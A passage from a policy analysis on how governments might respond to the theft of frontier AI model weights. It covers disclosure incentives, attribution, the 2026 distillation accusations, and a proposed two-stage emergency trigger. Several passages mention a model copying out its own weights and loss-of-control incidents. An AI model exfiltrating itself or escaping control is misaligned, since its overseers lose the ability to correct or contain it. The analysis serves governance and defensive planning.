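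The US attorney general can postpone disclosure by certifying that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, a second adds up to 30 more, and a third can add up to 60 in extraordinary national security cases. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken customers' call records, received two postponements, and told the public after 84 days. A theft of frontier weights would be an obvious candidate for the full 120 days. The postponement covers only the public announcement, so the government could still warn other states in confidence.

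### The victim's government

The victim's government may want to protect the source that revealed the theft. It may also want to hide its own failure to supervise the company. Both motives seem to have been present in 2015, after hackers stole records on about 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service. Press reports said that the Obama administration decided against formally blaming China partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence. The office's inspector general had warned about weak security for years, and the office's director resigned. A government that had let frontier developers choose their own level of protection would face similar questions after a theft of weights.

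A third motive is fear of what the public would demand. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rival states sometimes keep each other's secrets to stop a conflict from growing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian over the radio, but Washington kept quiet because voters might have demanded a wider war if they had known. Moscow hid its role for much the same reason. The two governments did not need an agreement because each could see that the other was holding back.

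Something similar could follow a theft of weights. The thief's government would deny the theft, and the victim's government would pretend not to know about it while quietly repairing software and restricting chip supplies. This might be the safest outcome for both governments, but it would be bad for every other country whose hospitals and banks run software that the stolen model can attack.

The secrecy in Carson's cases depends on leaders being able to ignore what they know. An emergency trigger takes away that option, so a government that fears escalation has a new reason not to report a theft. Limiting the first obligation to a confidential warning would weaken that reason. Allison Carnegie and Carson found in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that states share more intelligence with international bodies that can protect it.

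*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to work out when the victim of a cyberattack should blame the attacker. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, and the victim knows whether it can identify the attacker, but each has to guess the other's position. The attacker gains if the attack goes undetected or unpunished. The victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, but blaming an invulnerable one leaves it worse off than staying silent.

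A simplified version of the victim's choice shows how this works. Let g be the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, c its cost from blaming an invulnerable one, and v the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blame is worthwhile only if

v > c / (g + c)

If a failed accusation would hurt the victim three times as much as a successful one would help, the victim should accuse a state only when it is more than 75 percent sure that the state is vulnerable. The victim may also have the wrong culprit. If it is 80 percent sure who did it and 80 percent sure that this state is vulnerable, the probability that both are true is only 64 percent, so it should keep quiet. Robert Axelrod, one of the researchers, told Research & Development World that always blaming the attacker in public is a mistake because the attacker may not be vulnerable.

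A large power that steals model weights may be nearly invulnerable to retaliation if it has its own chip industry or controls minerals that others need. Its victim may also have stolen similar secrets from it and not want to discuss the theft.

The model treats silence as the victim's private choice and leaves out third countries. Hiding a theft can therefore serve a government's interests even when the rest of the world needs to know about it.

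### The accused state

An accused state has little to lose by denying a theft. Admitting it would invite sanctions and lawsuits, while few governments change their policy because a rival has denied something. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin denied that the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were Russian, but in April he acknowledged that Russian troops had been there. The denial brought little penalty beyond the sanctions over Crimea itself.

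Some denials are sincere, because officials may not know what contractors did. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into systems at the request of Chinese security agencies and sometimes on its own initiative, then offered the stolen data to dozens of the agencies' local bureaus. A provincial bureau could be running a model stolen this way while the foreign ministry truthfully said it knew of no theft.

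The accused state can also admit to having a capable model but say that its engineers built it independently, or that they distilled it from answers that anybody with an account could have collected. The distillation claim would help a thief because it would explain a strong resemblance between the two models. It would also take the case outside the sample clause, which excludes distillation. Comparing the weights would settle most such disputes, but the accused state would have to hand over its model.

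### The distillation accusations of 2026

A dispute over distillation offers the best evidence of how these arguments unfold. It involved the companies and governments that a theft of weights might well involve, though nobody alleged such a theft.

In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying American models through elaborate distillation pipelines, according to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

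The US government joined in that April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns. He did so a month before President Trump's trip to Beijing, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had found, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's model Fable while developing its own Kimi K3.

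The NSA, CISA and FBI followed on September 8 with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory. The agencies named six companies and wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic accused seven companies two days later, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two lists overlap but are not the same. The table combines Anthropic's figures from February and September, all of which are minimums.

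| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Named by the agencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million by February, 23 million from May to July | Yes |
| MiniMax | 13 million by February | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 by February, 12.1 million over 14 days in July | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million over 17 days in June and July | Yes |
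| Xiaomi | 400,000 over 20 days in March and April | No |
| SenseTime | No count; bought transcripts from resellers | No |
| StepFun | Not accused | Yes |

In February, Anthropic said that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's request data to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

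Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some forwarded requests contained customers' passwords and internal documents. The customers included a Chinese technology company and an IT worker handling data from a Russian government agency.

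These details are specific enough that a customer of Moonshot could check them by comparing its own requests with Anthropic's records. A match would be very hard to explain innocently. But outsiders cannot inspect the underlying account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

The agencies' advisory is weaker in places. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models that each company distilled without explaining how the agencies know. Some of the dates are impossible. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 appeared in January 2025, before Anthropic had released any of the four Claude models on the list. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the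 confusion but not the range of dates. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

The claim about Kimi K3 is also uncertain. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic, which would have the records, wrote that the campaigns it had attributed targeted its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai, which gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence, such as transcripts bought from resellers, but a panel would have to ask them.

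Most of the companies said little. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quoted a former SenseTime research director who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that four of the companies named in September did not immediately answer the Associated Press.

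In July, Moonshot employee Randy Xia responded sarcastically to a White House official's accusation that Kimi had copied from Anthropic. Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Xia joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in fifteen days. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The short gap rules out the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but not a final round of fine-tuning on them, which can take only days.

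Beijing gave two different answers to the American allegations. In July it insisted that China's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), and in September the foreign ministry again credited self-reliance. The commerce ministry instead defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The answers are compatible, since a company can do most of the work itself and distil the rest, but a government confident that no distillation had taken place would have little need to defend the practice.

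The commerce ministry was right about distillation itself. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones and that academics often distil company models for research. But the ministry's reply did not address the serious charge, which Just Security explains is that the companies used fraudulent accounts and deliberately got around the developers' defences.

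### False and inflated claims of theft

A developer risks little by alleging distillation, because it can present itself as a victim whose product is worth copying without admitting that anyone broke into its systems. This may be one reason why developers often allege distillation but rarely admit that their weights were stolen.

Such accusations can also explain away a rival's success. In February Anthropic, which has long supported American chip export controls, argued that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories was not evidence that the controls had failed. It attributed a significant part of that progress to distillation and concluded that the controls were still justified. In September, according to ABC News, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China distilled American models and so could "never get ahead". Both may believe the claim, but it suits them whether or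 not it is true. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the July accusation and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

An emergency trigger would give people further reasons to exaggerate. If the agreed response included a pause in training, a developer that had fallen behind could gain time by reporting a theft. An employee who thought AI was advancing too fast might present a suspicious log entry as proof of a theft. A developer whose model had escaped by itself might prefer to blame foreign spies. Criminals could offer fake weights for sale, though a buyer or investigator could expose the fake by asking for one layer and comparing it with the original.

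Governments can mislead an international body even when their officials are sincere. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim relied heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made it up. American officials had not questioned Curveball directly before the speech. A panel judging an alleged theft of weights should ask whether the accuser has spoken directly to its source.

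### How a judge should weigh each statement

A statement is useful evidence only if the speaker would be less likely to make it when it is false. Denials are usually weak evidence because a guilty party is almost as likely to make one as an innocent party. If a guilty state would deny a theft 98 percent of the time and an innocent one always would, a denial should lower a panel's estimate of the probability of guilt only from 60 percent to 59.5 percent.

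| Statement | Why it might be wrong | What the panel should request |
|---|---|---|
| A developer admits losing its weights | It may understate how much it lost, or blame the wrong thief | Records of the exit, and a search for other losses |
| A developer reports no evidence of theft | The records may have expired, or nobody looked | A list of the logs that existed and the dates they cover |
| A developer accuses a rival of copying | The accusation explains the rival's success | Account records for distillation, a weight comparison for theft |
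| A government accuses another on secret evidence | It may have a policy to defend, or one bad source | A private briefing for experts from a neutral country |
| The accused state denies the theft | Almost any state would | Access to the model and dated training records |
| An employee reports a concealed theft | The employee may hold a grudge or know only part of the story | Documents and a second witness |

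A developer's admission deserves the most weight, because admitting a theft hurts the developer. It still needs checking for omissions, as Google's 2010 announcement shows. An accusation is more convincing when it includes details that the accused could easily disprove if they were false, such as specific accounts and dates. If the accused company has the relevant records and responds only with general remarks about the industry, that counts somewhat against it.

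An accused state's actions are more informative than its denial. A thief would risk exposure by letting neutral experts compare its model's weights with the stolen ones, so an offer to allow this is good evidence of innocence, provided that the experts can verify they have the right model. A refusal is weaker evidence of guilt, because few governments would let foreigners examine their most advanced military or intelligence systems, whether or not they had stolen anything.

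### Rules that make silence harder

A company deciding whether to hide a theft has to consider what happens if the truth comes out. Let C be the cost of disclosing, q the chance that a hidden theft becomes known, and P the penalty for having hidden it. A company that hides the theft pays C + P with probability q, so disclosure is cheaper only if

P > C(1 − q)/q

If disclosing a theft would cost a developer $1 billion, and a hidden theft has a 10 percent chance of becoming known, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $9 billion to make disclosure the less expensive choice. This assumes that exposure would also bring the same $1 billion loss. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking its AI reporting law is too small to change the decision. Raising the chance of exposure to 50 percent would lower the necessary penalty to $1 billion.

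Whistleblowers are the most obvious way to raise the chance that a hidden theft is exposed, since dozens of employees may know about a serious investigation. SB 53 protects Californian staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Contractors and other employees who discover a theft may fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but mainly those who report law-breaking, and hiding a theft breaks no law where nothing requires the company to report it. A duty to report therefore also protects people who reveal that a company has ignored it. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

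Clear reporting duties may also change behaviour inside companies. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack when disclosure was more a matter of their own judgement, but were less likely to do so when state law plainly required them to report it. The evidence concerns share dealing, which is only indirectly related to concealment, but it supports a fixed rule over one that depends on whether managers consider a theft "material".

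Penalties for late disclosure have so far been small for companies. Yahoo waited almost two years to reveal the theft of data from about 500 million accounts, and in 2018 the SEC fined its successor $35 million, less than 1 percent of the $4.5 billion that Verizon had paid for Yahoo's main business. Personal liability may be a stronger deterrent, because a security chief who could go to prison has a strong reason to disclose a breach even if the chief executive wants to wait. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, hid a 2016 breach from regulators who were already investigating the company, and a jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022.

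Heavy penalties for hiding a theft can give a company a reason to avoid learning that its weights were stolen. It might keep logs for only a month or tell investigators not to put their conclusions in writing. Penalties should therefore also apply to missing records. At the same time, governments can make honest reporting less risky by letting developers report to the panel in confidence and barring the use of those reports in lawsuits. A 2022 US law on attacks against critical infrastructure gives companies' reports similar protection.

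## Whether the trigger needs a named thief

Even a developer that reports a theft on the day it finds out will seldom know who has the weights. In the eight well-known attacks, governments took a median of 131 days to formally accuse anyone, and some thefts will never be solved. Under the sample clause, the parties must respond once the panel finds that the weights were probably taken, even if nobody has been accused. Whether that is sensible depends on what the parties must then do, since some responses work equally well against any thief and others make sense only if the thief is known.

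### What each response requires

| Response | What governments must know first |
|---|---|
| Warning other governments and software makers | That a theft probably happened |
| Shared work on finding and repairing software flaws | That a theft probably happened |
| Security checks at other frontier developers | That a theft probably happened |
| A watch for the model in use | That a theft probably happened |
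| Searching for the copy, seizing it or cutting off its chips | Where the copy is |
| Demanding that the holder delete it | Who holds it |
| Sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation | Who took it, or who knowingly holds it |

After a theft, the developer still has the original model and can use it to search common software for the flaws that the thief's copy would find. Those flaws are the same whoever the thief is. Security checks at other companies are worthwhile because a method that worked against one company may work against others, as it did in the campaign Google disclosed in 2010. To watch for the stolen model, cloud companies could look for new customers with large, unexplained workloads, and investigators could test suspicious models as they appear.

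Investigators can learn where stolen weights are without learning who took them, or the reverse. Traffic records may lead to a rented server before anyone knows who rented it, and local police could seize the server with a court order. A spy may report that an intelligence service has the weights without knowing which data centre they are in. Governments could then impose sanctions but would not know where to search.

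Acting against a suspected culprit too soon can be a serious mistake. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) describe how the US Defense Department discovered intrusions into military networks in 1998, while preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Repairing the flaws they had used would have been the right decision whoever was responsible.

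### The case for acting without a culprit

Gomez and colleagues considered including intent in their escalation criteria but left it out. They reasoned that an assessor can decide whether an incident calls for international coordination without knowing the intent, that intent is rarely clear when the first decisions have to be made, and that the International Health Regulations apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

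Intent differs somewhat from identity, since a company may be sure that somebody robbed it on purpose without knowing who. But the first two reasons apply to identity at least as well. The comparison with disease is weaker, because a virus spreads in much the same way whoever released it, whereas the danger from a stolen model depends a good deal on what its holder can do and wants to do. An intelligence service with thousands of chips is more alarming than an employee who kept a copy as a souvenir. Governments that don't know which of these they face have to plan for the more dangerous one, and will often overreact. The first measures should therefore be modest, but governments shouldn't delay them until they can name the thief.

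The technical response to the WannaCry attack of 2017 began seven months before the United States accused North Korea of carrying it out. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes the response in Britain, where the new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the work and an independent researcher bought a domain name, which stopped the malware from spreading by the first evening. A stolen model probably couldn't be stopped so easily, so containing it would take longer, but the same kind of technical work could begin just as early.

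Knowing the culprit does not guarantee a joint response either. Nobody doubted that xAI was responsible when its model Grok produced sexualised images of real people. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, French investigators raided X's offices in Paris, and Britain, India and Brazil each took their own steps. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal. The governments had no agreed procedure for responding together, even though they knew who was responsible.

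### Four precedents

The clearest precedent for a duty that does not depend on blame is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreement that followed the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a government to notify the states at risk "forthwith". The government must also supply what it knows, including the "assumed or established cause", so it can report a best guess and correct it later. It must send updates, including on when the emergency is likely to end. Each party keeps the agency informed of its contact point for these messages, and the agency's own contact point must be available at all times.

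A duty to warn about stolen weights could copy nearly all of this, but breaches would be harder to detect. Neighbouring countries can measure fallout, as Swedish technicians did in April 1986 before the Soviet government had announced anything, so a government that hides a nuclear accident is likely to be caught. No instrument in another country would show that weights had left a data centre. The convention also requires very little of the states that receive a warning, so it is a model for the sample clause's duty to warn but not for its duty to respond.

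International inspectors in Syria had separate mandates for establishing facts and assigning blame. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons set up a mission to determine whether chemical weapons had been used there, but not who had used them. The next year the UN Security Council created a joint investigation by the UN and the organisation to identify those responsible. After the attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017, the fact-finding mission confirmed the use of sarin, a nerve agent, within 86 days. The joint investigation blamed the Syrian government 205 days after the attack. Russia, Syria's ally, repeatedly vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation, which ended that November.

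The fact-finding mission survived. If a single body had held both mandates, the vetoes might have ended both. This suggests that the panel that confirms a theft should not also name the thief, because the first accusation against a powerful state could end the panel. But the mission's findings did not oblige anyone to act, and chemical attacks in Syria continued in 2018.

Governments went further after explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea on September 26, 2022. Within days NATO called them sabotage without naming a culprit, and Norway sent forces to protect its oil and gas installations. By mid-October NATO had doubled its naval presence in the Baltic and North Seas to more than thirty ships. Many people in the West suspected Russia. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in 2024 without naming anyone, and German prosecutors later pursued Ukrainian suspects.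 The patrols were sensible whoever had planted the explosives, but early retaliation against Russia would have punished the wrong country if the German prosecutors are right.

Patrols could protect only the pipelines that were still intact, and security checks would likewise protect only the other developers. A broken pipe does no further harm once the gas has escaped, but a stolen model becomes more useful as the thief uses it. Governments therefore have even more reason to act early after a theft, but they also need measures aimed at the stolen copy.

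The response to COVID-19 is a less encouraging precedent. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 without settling where the virus had come from. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that disputes over its origin, together with politicised expertise and fragmented blame, still prevented countries from seeing it as a shared threat. Governments could still argue over who stole the weights, even if the trigger didn't require naming a thief. Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude that crises are most likely to produce lasting cooperation when they harm all the major powers equally. A theft by a major power would not do so, because the thief gains from it. A theft by criminals, or by a model acting on its own, would come closer to harming them all equally.

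### The case against

A response that binds every country may reward the thief. Suppose the agreed response included a pause in frontier training. A developer that had been a year behind before the theft would have the leading model and several months to study it while the leaders' training was paused. The stolen model would also stay competitive for longer, because no newer models would overtake it during the pause.

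Leaving pauses out of the automatic response mostly answers this objection. Repairing flaws and finding the stolen copy both make it less valuable to whoever holds it. But tighter security would still slow the leading developers a little without slowing the thief. There is also a good case for one narrow exception. If a model has copied out its own weights, its developer should stop running it until somebody understands how it got out. A pause would not reward a human thief in that case, and the same model could try again.

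A state could also steal weights, or fake a theft, to set off the emergency and hold back its rivals. An intruder with administrator rights could plant the necessary records in a developer's systems, and the panel might take weeks to notice. The temptation depends on how much the response burdens those rivals. If the automatic measures are light and lapse after a month, a staged theft achieves little. Inspections would make it more worthwhile, because a foreign inspector inside a rival's data centre could learn a great deal. Each country should therefore check its own developers and tell the others only the result.

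False alarms also do more damage each time they recur. Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives allow harm to build up unnoticed. A state that wanted to disable the trigger could keep faking thefts until governments stopped paying attention. This could happen even if the emergency measures did little harm when triggered by mistake. The panel would need to publish its past errors and require stronger evidence to support any type of record that someone has already forged.

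Another objection is that a developer with poor security could lose its weights and leave software makers and governments to pay for the repairs. Mengesha describes preparation for AI failures as a public good, in which companies tend to invest too little because a few organisations bear the costs while the benefits are spread widely. The developer's government could bill it without knowing who the thief was, but the prospect of a large bill would give the developer one more reason to hide the theft. A fund would avoid this if every frontier developer paid into it in advance, with those whose security was weaker paying more. A developer that reported a theft would then owe nothing extra for the response. Security would be hard to measure, however, because experts disagree about what it takes to stop the most capable attackers.

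Early action may also make the thief harder to catch. Once the emergency is public, the thief knows that the victim has noticed and can move the copy and destroy evidence. An intelligence agency that was secretly watching the thief could lose its source. Governments could keep the first few days confidential, but once hundreds of software makers are repairing unusual flaws, somebody will guess why. Acting early is usually still worthwhile, because much of the evidence is in the developer's logs, which the developer can preserve before any announcement.

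Finally, the thief's government may be a party to the agreement. It would then receive the warnings, and perhaps learn how much investigators knew. It could also exploit any list of unrepaired flaws it received. The developer should disclose each flaw only to the company that can repair it, and the panel should keep its evidence from the parties until it has a finding.

### What the deterrence model implies

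Baliga and colleagues use game theory to examine how uncertain attribution affects the threat of punishment. Their model has several possible attackers and one defender.

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. It knows how much it would gain, x, measured against a cost of 1 if the defender punishes it.
2. The defender sees a signal. It may see nothing unusual, or it may see evidence that points to one attacker more than the others.
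3. The defender chooses whom to punish, if anyone. It gains y from punishing the guilty attacker and y − 1, which is a loss, from punishing an innocent one.

The defender therefore punishes a suspect only if the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 percent sure. An attacker attacks only if x is greater than the resulting increase in its chance of being punished.

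The defender can see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. Because it can blame the wrong one, each attacker's decisions affect the others. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then run less risk, so they attack more often too. An alliance that assumed China was behind every theft of weights would make theft safer for everyone else.

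Better evidence can lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a single attacker gains 1/3 from an attack, and the defender punishes only if it is at least 50 percent sure. A warning appears after three-quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the attacker attacks at 25 percent of opportunities and the defender punishes after two-thirds of warnings. Then investigators learn to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and they find it after a quarter of attacks. A warning without the code is now less convincing, so the defender punishes after only a third of those warnings, and the attack rate rises to 33 percent.

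In another example, closer to the problem of stolen weights, the defender starts to notice attacks it used to miss, but many of them look like the work of the wrong attacker. The defender needs to be more than 75 percent sure who attacked before it punishes anyone, and it can no longer get above 67 percent, so it stops punishing altogether. The two attackers, which had been using 80 and 50 percent of their opportunities to attack, now use all of them. By the same logic, better monitoring by developers could weaken deterrence if it detected many thefts but identified few of the thieves.

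The model does support announcing penalties in advance, because the defender does better when it can commit to a policy. The best policy punishes clear cases more heavily but may punish ambiguous ones less. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) applies this to the theft of fighter jet plans from an American contractor, in which the evidence points to China but could be fake. It recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives a real case, the Titan Rain intrusions. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but rogue Chinese civilians or another country imitating China could have been responsible.

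It also strengthens the objection to pauses. A pause that benefits one thief raises that thief's x, and all the other attackers then attack more often too. Containment has the opposite effect if it makes stolen weights less valuable to every possible thief.

The model cannot settle whether governments should contain a theft before they know who did it, because the only response available to the defender in it is punishment. The defender's loss from the attack is fixed, so it cannot reduce the harm afterwards and neither gains nor loses by waiting. In a theft of weights, the harm may have hardly begun when the developer discovers it. The research's advice about retaliation is therefore not a reason to delay containment.

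### A worked decision

The numbers in the following example are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. Suppose that containment measures taken on the day of discovery would prevent harm worth 100 if the theft is real. This value halves every 30 days as the thief uses the model. The measures cost 10 whether or not the theft is real. The expected net gain is then

net gain = p × 100 × 2^(−t/30) − 10

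where p is the probability that the theft happened and t is the number of days since discovery. On day 14, with 80 percent confidence, the net gain is about 48. On day 120, with complete certainty, it is about −4, because the measures now cost more than they could save. Even for a certain theft, they stop being worthwhile after about 100 days. On day 14, by contrast, they are worthwhile at any confidence above 14 percent.

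Waiting has two advantages, and the table includes both. On day 14 there is still a 20 percent chance that there was no theft, so governments that wait until they know will not waste money on a false alarm. They can also decide on day 120 that it is too late to act, which leaves them with a gain of zero instead of a loss. The table also shows the results if the measures cost 60 instead of 10, as a pause in training might.

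| The value of acting halves every | Cost 10, act on day 14 | Cost 10, wait until day 120 | Cost 60, act on day 14 | Cost 60, wait until day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 10 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| 30 days | 48 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 90 days | 62 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 year | 68 | 56 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 years | 69.8 | 70.2 | 20 | 30 |

If the measures cost 10, waiting is better only when the half-life is longer than about eight years, because waiting avoids only a 20 percent chance of wasting that 10, an expected loss of 2. If they cost 60, waiting is better once the half-life exceeds about 15 months. It is also better than acting on day 14 when the half-life is about a month or less, but only because measures that expensive are not worth taking by day 14. A half-life of years seems unlikely, since some harms from a stolen model could begin within days and open-weight models may catch up within months.

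Penalties are different because punishing the wrong state does harm. Suppose a penalty has a value of 100 if it hits the thief, and that value halves with every two years of delay. Imposing the penalty always subtracts 10, and hitting an innocent state subtracts a further 200. Imposing it on day 14, with 50 percent confidence in the culprit, would produce an expected loss of 61. Imposing it on day 120, with 90 percent confidence, would produce an expected gain of 50. Even if investigators had only a 50 percent chance of ever becoming that confident, waiting would have an expected value of 25.

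### A two-stage design

These results favour a trigger with two stages. The fact of theft starts containment, and attribution unlocks penalties.

| | Stage one: containment | Stage two: penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | The panel finds it more likely than not that a listed model's weights left | A separate body finds clear and convincing evidence of who took the weights or knowingly holds them |
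| Measures | Confidential warnings, repairs, security checks, a watch for the model | Demands for deletion, sanctions, limits on chip sales |
| Who must act | Every party | Each party, from a list of penalties agreed in advance |
| Review | Every 30 days, and the measures lapse unless the panel renews them | Every six months, or whenever important new evidence appears |
| Ends when | The measures no longer reduce the danger, or the theft no longer seems likely | The holder proves deletion, or the finding turns out to be wrong |

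Stage two should require at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as a payment trail and an intercepted message, because a thief can forge one kind more easily than two. The agreement should exclude military retaliation, because few states would promise in advance to take part in it and a mistake could start a war.

If the stolen copy is on a rented server, the local police can seize it during stage one without accusing the host country. Searching a government's own data centre amounts to accusing that government, so it should require either its consent or a stage two finding.

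The panel needs clear grounds for ending stage one, because governments are usually reluctant to admit that an emergency was unnecessary. It should end the emergency if investigators recover the only copy, if new evidence reduces the probability of theft to below 25 percent, or if anyone can download an equally capable model. The 25 percent limit is well below the 50 percent needed to start the emergency, so that small pieces of evidence don't repeatedly start and end it. The panel should also end the emergency once software makers have repaired the important flaws and the watch has found nothing for several months. In that case the thief may still have the model, so an ordinary cybersecurity agency should continue the watch.

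Investigators can keep trying to identify the thief after stage one has ended. If they succeed after two years, it may be too late for containment but not for sanctions. A spy might also identify the thief before the developer has found any trace of the theft. Both stages could then begin at once, provided that the panel can test the spy's account.

This design's weakness is that stage two may never begin. The most capable thieves are the hardest to identify, and a powerful state could block the attribution body's work, as Russia did with the joint investigation in Syria. The thief would then go unpunished and keep a less valuable copy. That result is unsatisfying, but requiring a named thief would be worse, because the thief would still go unpunished and the copy would keep its full value.

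### What current proposals say

None of the main proposals for AI emergencies contains this design, though several have parts of it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend treaties drafted in advance, agreed "red lines" and emergency powers that start automatically under predefined conditions. Their example of advance drafting is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, whose text was ready years before governments could agree to it. None of the AI crises they describe begins with stolen weights. They recommend joint attribution so that allies can give a shared account of a crisis, but do not make it a condition for responding. They also judge that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights, which would rule out the best test in stage two, comparing the suspect model with the original.

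*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines emergencies with no human culprit. The researchers found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant resources before anyone detects the problem, which is a strong argument for treating self-exfiltration as a sufficient trigger. They treat the security of weights mainly as something to strengthen before an emergency.

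Just Security's article proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's counterpart, share incident data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. Governments would also sign notification agreements with a minimum duty to respond that every signatory could meet. The proposal is close to stage one and would not need a new treaty body. But it is meant for harms that a regulator has already identified, so it would need an additional rule for thefts that have not yet harmed anyone.

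Mengesha says current company policies do not cover certain scenarios, including one in which a model exfiltrates itself but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. A registry would suit stage one well, because a cloud company could commit to a search without knowing who it was searching for.

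The most forceful proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft lets a state take "protective actions" on credible evidence that any state or other actor is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. Such actions can include sabotage and military strikes, normally after sanctions and other measures have failed. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. An international agency could also inspect a suspected site on 24 hours' notice if a majority of its 15-member council agreed.

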